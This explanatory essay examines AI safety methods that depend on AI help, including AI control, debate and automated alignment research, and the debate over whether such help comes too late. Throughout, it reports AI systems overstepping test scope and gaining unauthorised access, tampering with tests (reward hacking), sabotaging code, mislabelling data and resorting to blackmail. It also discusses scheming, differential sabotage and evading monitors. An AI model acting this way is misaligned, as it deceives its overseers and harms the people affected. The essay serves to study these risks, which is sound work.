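# Safety Techniques That Depend on the Capabilities They Are Meant to Make Safe

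## What it means for a safety technique to depend on AI capability

AI safety research, which looks for ways to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, increasingly uses AI itself. Developers have models grade other models' answers, search logs for signs of misbehaviour and write the code for safety experiments. Several leading plans for making future systems safe would hand most of the work to AI. But if a safety technique works only once AI is very capable, dangerous systems may arrive before the technique is ready.

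### Alignment, reward hacking and scheming

The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of AI safety research priorities, gives a common definition of *alignment* as the work of making an AI's goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intended. *Misalignment* is a failure to match those intentions. Scientists still cannot say what goals today's models have, if any, so most current research tries to align only their behaviour. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

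*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests its program must pass. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that had no honest solution, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). That is close to a worst case. Rates across the models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) ranged from 0% to 13.9%. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), more models tended to try cheating on harder tasks, while recent Claude models no longer showed the behaviour that users had reported in earlier ones. The rates come from different tasks and set-ups, so averaging them would mean little.

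*Scheming*, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, is a more specific worry. Unlike a reward hacker, which may cheat openly, a schemer would behave well whenever it expected to be observed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, breaks the idea into separate claims: that a model has goals its makers would reject, that it tends to act on them unprompted, and that it uses subterfuge to hide them. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others. People who worry about scheming don't necessarily think present models are badly aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" and saw the danger in later ones.

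### Four approaches that put AI to work

The *helper model* does the safety work, and the *target model* is the one that work is meant to make safe. They can be the same model.

In *automated alignment research*, AI agents take over the work of alignment researchers, from proposing ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain in which Agent N and human researchers work out how to align Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, Agent N+1 helps assess Agent N+2.

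In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, which would let the judge rule correctly on questions too hard to answer alone. Debate belongs to a family of methods called *scalable oversight*, which let weaker supervisors give accurate feedback to stronger AI systems.

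*Interpretability* studies the computation inside a model, while most testing looks only at its outputs. In AI-assisted interpretability, a helper model does some of the analysis, for example by writing a short label for what activates each artificial neuron.

Developers using *AI control* assume that the target may be scheming and try to get useful work out of it anyway. They restrict what it can access, have a weaker but more trusted model watch its actions, and send suspicious actions to people. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's terms, from *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, this acts on an AI's options and leaves its motivations unchanged.

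### A test for dependence

A safety technique depends on AI capability if removing its helper model, while leaving the target model unchanged, would stop the technique from running.

| Technique | What is left without a helper model |
|---|---|
| Human-rated training | All of it: people score the target's answers, and training reinforces the ones that score well |
| Human-run tests | All of it: people write prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and read the replies |
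| Limits on access | All of it: permissions, passwords and isolated computers need no AI |
| Capability restraint | All of it: developers slow down or stop |
| Automated alignment research | Only ordinary research by people |
| Debate | Nothing, since the debaters are gone |
| AI-assisted interpretability | Part: people can study a model's components by hand, a few at a time |
| AI control | Part: access limits and human audits stay, and round-the-clock monitoring goes |

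*Capability restraint* means slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI when safety requires it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) recounts, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) after a run of misalignment incidents.

A technique can pass this test and still fail on a strong target. Training on human ratings works without a capable AI helper, but raters reward what looks right to them, and a chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions. The ratings become less reliable as the target's work gets harder for the raters to understand. This weakness is much of the reason for interest in debate and automated research, which do need an AI helper.

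A technique that fails the test only in part can often still be used without the AI capability, but on a smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one example. After several Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, which plain text search can find. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. People could in principle do that review instead, but at one minute per transcript it would take one person roughly 77 years of full-time work.

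### Ability, trust and checking

Saying that a technique "needs a capable AI" conflates three requirements. The technique may need a helper able to do the work, a helper that people can trust to do it, and a checker able to tell good work from bad. Any one of these can be missing when the other two are present, and Bowkis and colleagues describe what happens to automated alignment research in each case.

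If the agents lack the ability, they and their human colleagues find no way to align the next model. This is the mildest of the failures, because everyone knows it has happened. Even when a model has the ability, someone also has to get it to do the task as well as it can, which researchers call *elicitation*. A model that could write a good critique of a safety argument may write a bland one if its training never rewarded good critiques.

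An untrustworthy AI helper may sabotage safety work. For example, a scheming model asked to design a test for scheming has an obvious reason to design a weak one. Deliberate, long-term sabotage of this kind remains a fear about future systems, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which frontier models, acting as autonomous agents, sabotaged code and mislabelled data. Safety researchers now delegate both coding and labelling to models.

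Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about the case where no one can reliably check the AI helper's work, because it can go wrong without any bad intent. The helper tries to do the task well but makes a mistake, reviewers miss it, and a developer deploys a misaligned model, confident that it is safe. How likely this is depends on the task. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while *fuzzy* tasks do not. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong as well as uncertain. Judging how far results from a small model apply to a large one may be one of these.

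A good checker can replace trust. If a program can verify every step of a proof, the motives of the proof's author hardly matter. Checking is still needed when the helper is perfectly trustworthy, because it can still make mistakes. If the checker is itself a model, all three requirements apply to it too, which is easy to forget.

### Which model does the helping

The helper can be the target model itself, a model from an earlier generation, or a tool built for one job. The choice matters a lot in code review, for example. Suppose a company's newest model writes changes to the software that trains its successor, and the company wants every change reviewed in case one is sabotage.

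The company could give the review to a second copy of the same model. The copy can follow whatever the original wrote, but trust is a serious obstacle. If the author is scheming, the reviewer probably is too, and it may well recognise its own work, since models can pick up on subtle clues to who wrote a text. Even without scheming, the two share weights and training data, so the reviewer is apt to miss the same bugs as the author. A copy can still catch slips, and companies do use models this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from its own models, includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

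Last year's model is easier to trust as a reviewer, because the company has watched it work for months and its limited capability limits how elaborate a plot it could carry out. But it may not be capable enough to do the review well, and this doubt grows with the capability gap between it and the model whose work it reviews. The chain from Agent N to Agent N+1 depends on keeping that gap small at every step. The two generations may also have learned from much of the same data, so their blind spots are likely to overlap.

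A narrow tool, such as a scanner that flags known types of security flaw, removes most of the worry about motives because it lacks the general intelligence to form a plan. But it will miss any sabotage that looks like a legitimate design decision, so a person or a more general model has to judge what each change is for. A technique that uses only the narrow tool hardly depends on advanced AI, but it covers much less of the problem.

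### Two thresholds

Whether a technique works in time depends on two levels of AI capability. The *usefulness threshold* is the level at which a helper model makes the technique work. The *danger threshold* is the level at which a misaligned model could cause catastrophe despite the countermeasures in place. Both ideas draw on Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety*, which describes a "sweet spot" where AI can greatly help safety but cannot yet disempower humanity.

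Both thresholds can change. Better computer security or closer monitoring raises the danger threshold, because a model then needs more skill to get past them. Better elicitation lowers the usefulness threshold, because people can then get more useful work out of weaker models. Carlsmith also allows that different uses of AI may have different thresholds, so models might be able to help people negotiate agreements before they can do alignment research.

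For a safety tool to mature ahead of its risk, AI has to reach the tool's usefulness threshold first and then leave enough time to build the tool, test it and put it to use. Write U for the usefulness threshold, D for the danger threshold and v for the speed at which the most capable models improve. If v stays constant, the time available is

$$T = \frac{D - U}{v}$$

and the tool matures in time only if T is longer than the work takes. Suppose the gap between the thresholds amounts to eight months of progress at the current pace, and the tool needs a year of development. The tool comes too late, even though AI became useful before it became dangerous. Halve the pace and there are sixteen months, which is enough. Capability restraint works on v, countermeasures on D and elicitation on U. The assumption of a constant v is generous, because AI that speeds up AI research would shorten T.

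In practice, nobody knows exactly where D lies. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Evaluators have trouble measuring even capability, which should be easier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If it is this hard to tell whether existing models have crossed an early-warning threshold, a plan that relies on stopping short of the danger threshold needs a wide margin.

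### Why one scale is not enough

Describing capability in terms of thresholds treats it as a single quantity that goes up. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay called this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. Carlsmith replied that more complicated versions had not seemed worth the loss of simplicity.

The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes at least three dimensions of AI capability: autonomy, generality, and intelligence within a domain. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent within its domain but has almost no autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. Both are easy to control, while the systems that are hardest to align or control combine all three dimensions.

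General-purpose models also have uneven capabilities. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A plausible reason is that machines can check answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can reward correct work in enormous quantities. People have to provide the reward for judgements such as whether the evidence shows a model to be safe, and they may be wrong.

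The thresholds for usefulness and danger may depend on different skills. Weighing evidence about alignment takes judgement, while breaking into a computer network takes technical skill, and success at it is easy to verify. A developer who trains hard on the verifiable skills could produce a model that passes the danger threshold while it is still a poor judge of safety arguments. A developer who builds a narrow tool for one safety job could keep improving it for years without coming near the danger threshold.

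## The objection that AI help with alignment comes too late to be safe

Handing alignment research to AI only works if AI gets good at that research while people can still use it safely. Some critics think this can't happen. On their view, any AI that could solve alignment is one that people would have to align before daring to run it, so the help arrives too late. This *ordering objection* has three premises:

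1. Aligning AI far more capable than people takes more research, or better research, than people will produce unaided in the time they have.
2. An AI able to produce that research could already cause a catastrophe.
3. Nobody can safely use such an AI without first aligning it.

If all three hold, the plan is circular, because somebody has to solve alignment before the AI that was meant to solve it can start work.

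### Who makes the objection

In *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue that the race to build advanced AI could end in human extinction. The objection takes its name from a passage that Carlsmith quotes, according to which plans to align AI step by step with the help of AI have an "ordering error", because "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". Leahy and colleagues object that these plans assume alignment will be solved somewhere along the way, though nobody has proposed how to solve it beyond getting unaligned AIs to help.

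Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make much the same argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Josh Clymer quotes the key passage in a reply, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem and, if honest, would say so. In their view, solving it would take an AI that outdoes humanity's geniuses, and such an AI would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy".

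*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* relies on fewer premises. It argues that companies planning to have AI align its successors are admitting they can't solve the problem themselves, and are betting on an untried technique to solve a problem of unknown difficulty. That is a fair reason to demand strong evidence before relying on the plan. It doesn't show that the plan fails, since an AI slightly better than people might be able to solve the problem.

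Critics who accept the objection generally want more time. MIRI expects human extinction by default unless governments halt development, and its research leaders put the chance above 90% without an aggressive policy response. According to a statement Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares thought, as of early 2024, that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to first enhance human minds, for example by uploading them to computers, and then leave alignment to those smarter people. Conjecture, Leahy's company, also wants to buy time, and meanwhile works on keeping AI from becoming *superintelligent*, meaning far more capable than any person.

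### How much research people can do in time

Both sides mostly agree that researchers won't finish alignment without AI help at the current pace of AI development. Leahy and colleagues think the work requires Nobel-prize-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and suspect there isn't enough time. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) rates the difficulty lower, above the steam engine and probably below the Apollo programme in person-years of effort, but still estimates that the field is 10–20% done and not on track to finish. That figure is a guess, too rough to rely on. More encouragingly, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) that basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected, though people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

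Carlsmith gives a further reason to doubt that people can keep up alone, based on two feedback loops. In the *AI capability feedback loop*, more capable AI does more of the research that produces even more capable AI. In the *AI safety feedback loop*, AI that people can already use safely helps them make new levels of capability safe, measure the risk of going further, and hold back when the risk is too high. Progress on any of these lets people safely use more capable AI, which can then help more. If alignment research has to run at human speed while capability research runs on AI labour, the capability loop outpaces the safety loop, and only a lot of capability restraint could prevent that.

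Carlsmith takes the shortage of human research as a reason to use AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares take it as a reason to stop building more AI. Neither of them thinks the problem is beyond human science. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that ordinary science would manage with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that people have limited time and must succeed on the first try that matters, because a failure at a dangerous level of capability kills everyone. He and Soares add, in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* on their book's website, that nobody can yet explain why the Bing chatbot threatened its users, and that existing models offer enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades.

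A long enough halt would therefore make the first premise false. Carlsmith also wants capability restraint, but he doubts that anyone will achieve a sustained global pause and thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI help now. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) takes a commonsense position between the two. On this account, alignment needs many rounds of experiments on things like honesty and monitoring, rather than one clever idea. AI can speed up those experiments, but it isn't a "magic bullet". People also can't wait for AI to finish the job, because companies will keep deploying it in higher-stakes settings in the meantime.

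### Whether an AI useful for alignment must be dangerous

*AGI Ruin* gives the fullest argument that useful AI is dangerous AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.) A developer that builds only weak, safe AI does nothing to stop a careless rival from building a strong one six months later. Yudkowsky concludes that the leading developer has to use its AI for a *pivotal act*, one that stops everyone else from building unaligned AGI. His stock example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He explicitly doesn't advocate this, and offers it only as a rough measure of the power required. He argues that an AI able to do that could also kill everyone, and that checking its plan beforehand wouldn't help, because an AI whose plans people could fully follow would be weaker than humans.

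Alignment research isn't obviously a pivotal act, though, because it produces text and code that people can examine and test before relying on them. When a task has clear criteria for success, people can also check results they could never have found themselves. A lot of alignment research has less clear criteria, and Yudkowsky's argument still largely applies to it.

Carlsmith also doubts that any single act has to save the world. He follows the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in expecting safety to improve through many smaller actions, a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". AI could help prove that software is secure, forecast risks, or work out how two countries could verify an agreement to slow down. None of these tasks obviously requires an AI capable of overthrowing anyone. Yudkowsky's point about competition still applies, however, because safety improvements at one company achieve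 little if a less careful company ignores them.

The sweet spot answers the premise more directly, because the level of capability at which an AI becomes too smart to be safe isn't fixed. For Carlsmith, it depends on whether the AI has an *option* for disempowering humanity with a non-trivial chance of success, which depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. An AI that could copy itself out of a badly secured data centre may have no such option in a well secured one. An AI that could design a pathogen has less to gain from it in a world with cheap rapid tests and good disease surveillance. AI can help build these countermeasures, and developers can also restrict a model's access directly, as they do in AI control.

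Clymer disputes the premise by arguing that the job requires less ability. He thinks it takes only agents that people can trust with machine learning research tasks lasting about a year, not an AI that outdoes humanity's geniuses. He allows that it may take thousands of these agents, which would together be smarter than any genius, but he asks whether a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. The question is reasonable, but it concerns the agents' motives rather than their ability. If the researcher isn't trustworthy, a thousand copies could be very dangerous, so his answer depends on how well developers can align the agents in the first place.

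Recent evidence rules out the strongest version of the premise, that AI can't contribute to alignment at all until it is dangerous. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general capability. Around the same time, METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's current models to be low. But public benchmarks already measured all ten failures, so the agents had scores to improve. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with aligning AI much smarter than people, and no benchmark measures success at that. According to a Lawfare review of their book, one of the questions they leave open is what happens before the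 first superhuman system, and the dispute over this premise depends largely on the answer.

### How long the window stays open

Even if AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous, the time between the two may be too short to help. Suppose, as a toy example, that people could score AI capability in points. Models become useful for alignment research at 60 points and dangerous at 80, and the most capable models gain 5 points a month. Developers would then have (80 − 60) / 5 = 4 months to use these models for alignment research before they become dangerous.

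| Toy case | Usefulness threshold | Danger threshold | Points gained a month | Months in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 80 | 5 | 4 |
| Developers halve the pace | 60 | 80 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Countermeasures improve | 60 | 90 | 5 | 6 |
| Both of these | 60 | 90 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Danger comes before usefulness | 60 | 55 | 5 | None |
| Progress speeds up sharply | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1 |
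| Developers elicit poorly | 75 | 80 | 5 | 1 |

Slowing down and improving countermeasures multiply each other's effect. Halving the pace adds four months in the starting case, but six once better countermeasures have raised the danger threshold to 90.

Carlsmith sees three main ways the sweet spot could fail. First, it may not exist, because by the time AI is useful enough, it can already disempower humanity. The danger threshold might even come first, as in the toy case where it is 55. Second, the window may exist but be too narrow, given the speed of progress, for developers to use it. Third, developers may have plenty of time but be unable to elicit the abilities they need. In that case, a model with 60 points of capability can do good alignment research, but nobody gets good research from models until they reach 75, if ever.

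Whether people accept this objection depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, complained that its overall view relies on a very fast takeoff, and raised the possibility of three years of work with near-human AI. For the 20-point window to last that long, progress would have to slow to just over half a point a month. Two people who agree about both thresholds can still disagree about whether to rely on AI help if one expects the window to last three years and the other expects four months.

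If developers can hold back only so much, Carlsmith thinks the window may be the best time to do it. A month's pause when the models are at 70 allows a month of research with strong AI help, whereas research during a pause before they reach 60 would be mostly human. He is wary of this argument, though, because early restraint may make later restraint easier, since people get practice at coordinating and build the institutions for it. There is also some reason to doubt that developers who plan to race ahead and stop at the last moment will actually stop. And it may be hard to tell when AI has entered the window, let alone when it is about to leave.

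### How aligned the helper has to be

In this objection, "align" means both aligning an AI far more capable than people and making a helper model safe enough to work on that problem. The third premise, that nobody can safely use a dangerous AI without first aligning it, sounds almost true by definition, but it makes the plan circular only if making the helper safe is about as hard as aligning the more capable AI.

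Clymer thinks an AI that does long research tasks would be much easier to align than one that suddenly gets vast new powers. He understands why people expect trouble from sudden new powers, since nobody has seen how the AI behaves with them. But developers would train the research AI to follow instructions on year-long tasks and then give it other year-long tasks, so its work would be much like its training. He allows that it might scheme anyway, but thinks the question could go either way.

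A commenter named Vaniver replied that this assumes the conclusion. Vaniver argued that an AI people can trust with a year of research is more like a solution to alignment than anything they have now, and that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. That was in 2025, and recent Claude models seem to cheat less in ordinary use. Vaniver's more lasting point is that a program can catch an AI tampering with its tests, but it is much less clear how to tell whether a proposed change to training makes the next model more obedient or better at evading oversight.

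Vaniver and Clymer also disagreed about whether existing models scheme. Vaniver cited a 2025 report in which models seemed to be scheming and countermeasures didn't fully stop them. Clymer had examined some of the evidence and wasn't convinced. In an Anthropic test where a model had resorted to blackmail, he found that it did so far less often after he removed an instruction to pursue its goals at any cost, and only a few percent of the time after he told it not to subvert company policy. One of the 2025 report's authors said that current models aren't well described as *consistently* scheming. This doesn't settle how a more capable research agent would behave, but it makes it harder to assume that such an agent would scheme.

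Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect current training methods to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn reward, and which would lead to disaster in a powerful AI. Carlsmith grants that even slightly wrong goals could ruin the future if an AI's goals are long-term and it pursues them extremely hard. But he wants to build a different kind of AI, one that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue, and it only has to do so in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares it to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for real use even though they make mistakes no person would make. If AI in the sweet spot follows instructions about as reliably as current models do, he finds it plausible that people could get an enormous amount of useful work out of it, including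 alignment research. He wrote this shortly before joining Anthropic and says he was speaking only for himself.

The comparison with image classifiers is weakest where mistakes are most dangerous. Misclassifying a cat rarely does much harm and developers can correct it, but an AI that wrongly takes its first real chance to seize power may leave nobody able to correct it. Carlsmith accepts that people would have to predict the AI's behavior in that situation without having observed it there, and that strange motives make this harder. He also accepts that an AI with *some* long-term goals might obey every prohibition literally while finding a way around it. Even a perfectly obedient AI can make the honest mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

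The third premise is too strong for AI in the sweet spot. Such an AI has no realistic way to take over, so it can be somewhat misaligned and still do useful work. But Vaniver rightly warns against mistaking systems that are not yet dangerous for systems that are aligned. A good record in the sweet spot is therefore much weaker evidence than people would like about how the same methods will work on stronger models.

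### Past the danger threshold

If developers keep making AI more capable, it will eventually be able to disempower humanity despite countermeasures. Carlsmith calls this range of capability the "spicy zone". Safety there depends on the AI's motives, because people are relying on it to choose not to take over. He doubts that restricting AI's options can work all the way up to superintelligence, partly because catching superhuman strategies takes superhuman monitoring. People could also decide not to build AI that capable.

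The danger increases gradually. If an AI had only one way to take over, which required many copies to work together and would probably fail, a modest reluctance to try might be enough to stop it. But if a single copy could easily take over in a dozen ways, its motives would have to rule out all of them.

The ordering objection is basically right that people need good evidence about an AI's motives before they let it operate in this range. But weaker AI inside the window can do the work that produces this evidence. In the toy example, developers have until the models reach 80 to learn how to give an AI motives they can trust at 81. If they can't tell whether they have succeeded, they have to stop.

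### What could still spoil the help

Carlsmith raises three core objections to his own proposal. The *dangerous rogue options* objection restates the ordering objection. AI with enough capability and access to help could also disempower humanity, so people would need to have substantially aligned it already. The problems described by the other two objections can make the plan fail even if the sweet spot exists.

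*Evaluation failures* occur when people can't tell good safety work from bad, and so can't train a model to do it well. In *differential sabotage*, an AI that seeks power deliberately does safety research badly while doing capability research well. This is easier when safety work is poorly checked. Developers would see a strong researcher making poor progress in one difficult field, which is roughly what they would see from an honest AI if alignment were simply hard.

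Some of Carlsmith's worries are more practical. AI may become good at capability research long before it becomes good at safety research, and too little time may be left once it can help. Companies may also devote too little to safety when they could use the same AI to build their next product. A commenter raised this last worry with Clymer, asking whether people would just use trustworthy automated researchers to build smarter AI. Carlsmith adds that talk of using AI for safety could become an excuse to push ahead with dangerous capabilities. Trustworthy AI wouldn't fix any of this by itself, since it would presumably be as willing to build the next product as to work on safety.

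### Wentworth's criticism

The commenter John Wentworth accepted Carlsmith's single capability scale as a reasonable toy model but had more serious complaints about the rest of the picture. Carlsmith tracks a *capability frontier*, the most capable AI a developer has built, and a *safety range*, the most capable AI it can safely deploy. Wentworth found the safety range ambiguous. It could mean what a company could safely deploy if it did everything right, or what it could safely deploy given how well large companies actually coordinate. He said that no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field.

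He also asked whose lines these are, since each developer has its own and humanity's survival depends on all of them. In the toy example, suppose the leading company has good countermeasures and a danger threshold of 90, so its window lasts six months. A rival starts one month behind, at 55 points, with weaker countermeasures and a threshold of 80, which it crosses after five months. If the leader halves its pace, its window grows to twelve months, but the rival still crosses its threshold after five.

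Wentworth also complained that the two lines aren't independent, so it's unclear why anyone should think about them separately. The AI that strengthens the countermeasures can also speed up capability research. Suppose it helps raise the danger threshold from 80 to 90, but also doubles the pace to 10 points a month once models pass 70. Models then take two months to climb from 60 to 70 and two more to reach 90. The total is four months, the same time they would have taken to reach the old threshold of 80 at the original pace.

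Carlsmith replied that he had named several of these complications in an earlier essay, including the importance of multiple actors. He agreed that the lines aren't independent, but found it natural to think of risk growing with capability and safety having to keep up. That picture seems fair for explaining the idea, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how many months a real company has, since the rival's position and the effect on research speed can each cancel the gain from better countermeasures.

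Wentworth's broader criticism was that the essay classifies what people say about AI safety more than what might go wrong. He thought the three core objections described the debate well but were only loosely connected to how future AI will behave. Carlsmith conceded that he might be too anchored on the existing debate and that it is generally better to discuss failure modes than objections. He then asked Wentworth what substantive issues the list had missed.

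## Automated alignment research: what AI systems can already do

When a program can score the result, AI agents now do some alignment research faster and more cheaply than people. They have more trouble deciding what the program should score, and there is little evidence yet about how well they do the most conceptual work.

### The history of the plan

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested that people might not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could aim for a "minimal viable product", a start-up term for the simplest usable version of a product, which in this case meant an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. Leike didn't think this AI had to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once, and because people often find it easier to recognise a good idea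 than to come up with one.

OpenAI made this a company goal the next year. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever announced a team that would try to work out how to align superintelligence within four years, using 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. They planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a vast scale.

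Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sets a higher standard with the "alignment MVP", an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith considers it a better first target than aligned superintelligence because it can't be harder to build and may be much easier. People may continue to supervise its work.

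None of the systems described below meets Carlsmith's definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI is aiming for a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Four kinds of research task

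Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a clear measure improved. In "normal science", they check experiments, hypotheses and mathematics by well-established methods. In "conceptual research", which for Carlsmith includes philosophy and futurism, neither experiments nor proofs can settle much, and people mostly have to think about it. A slightly different ranking is more useful for asking what a helper model must be able to do:

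| Task | Example | How people can tell whether it went well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | Train a model on a given dataset and report the result | The code works and the result repeats |
| Improving a score | Find a training method that makes a model less deceptive on given tests | The score rises without cheating |
| Choosing what to measure | Decide what a good test of deception contains | Partly experiment, partly judgement |
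| Conceptual work | Argue whether evidence from weak models applies to much stronger ones | Mostly judgement |

Improving a score is an *outcome-gradable* task, because an objective measure can grade the result without an expert judging each answer. Much of the work lower in the table is hard to supervise, and mistakes in it can go unnoticed.

Agents already do much of the coding. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, and OpenAI doubts that research as a whole is speeding up as much.

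### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents an open alignment problem. People may one day have to train AI that is smarter than they are, and they will make mistakes when they judge its answers. To imitate this, researchers train a stronger model on a small, weak model's labels, some of which are wrong. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one, and ideally to perform as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

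The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chatbot replies, the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75, and a student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

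Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for a total of 800 agent-hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. With the made-up scores above, the student would be right 64.6% of the time with the researchers' result and 79.4% with the agents'.

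The comparison isn't quite even. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours, and the agents could invent new methods, whereas the researchers were tuning old ones. But Wen and colleagues wanted to know what agents can do at scale, and at $22 an hour a developer can afford a lot of agent-hours.

Each agent worked in an isolated environment without access to the correct labels. It could run experiments, send predictions to a scoring server, and share findings and code with the other agents. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow also reduced progress, because it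 led agents to run full experiments before testing the basic idea with smaller ones.

One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.75, checks whether the teacher gave the same label to examples that the strong model represents internally in similar ways. A label that disagrees with all its neighbours is more likely to be wrong, so the method trains the student on the half of the data where the labels fit best. Wen and colleagues found this idea "alien" but could still understand it. They also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them, which supports Leike's claim that judging is easier, at least on a problem with a clear score.

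#### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The agents developed their methods on chat data, so the researchers tried the best two on mathematics and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgements from before training, which were poor for code.

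A trial on a production model went worse. Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training systems. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example and corrects its labels using the strong model's initial preferences. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak on this data to correct much, and Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited them badly by asking only for a one-letter answer. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so Wen and colleagues don't seem to have tried the one that reached 0.97. One failed attempt is weak evidence about automated research in general, but it shows that a method can score very well on small models and produce no clear gain on a production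 model.

#### How the agents chased the score

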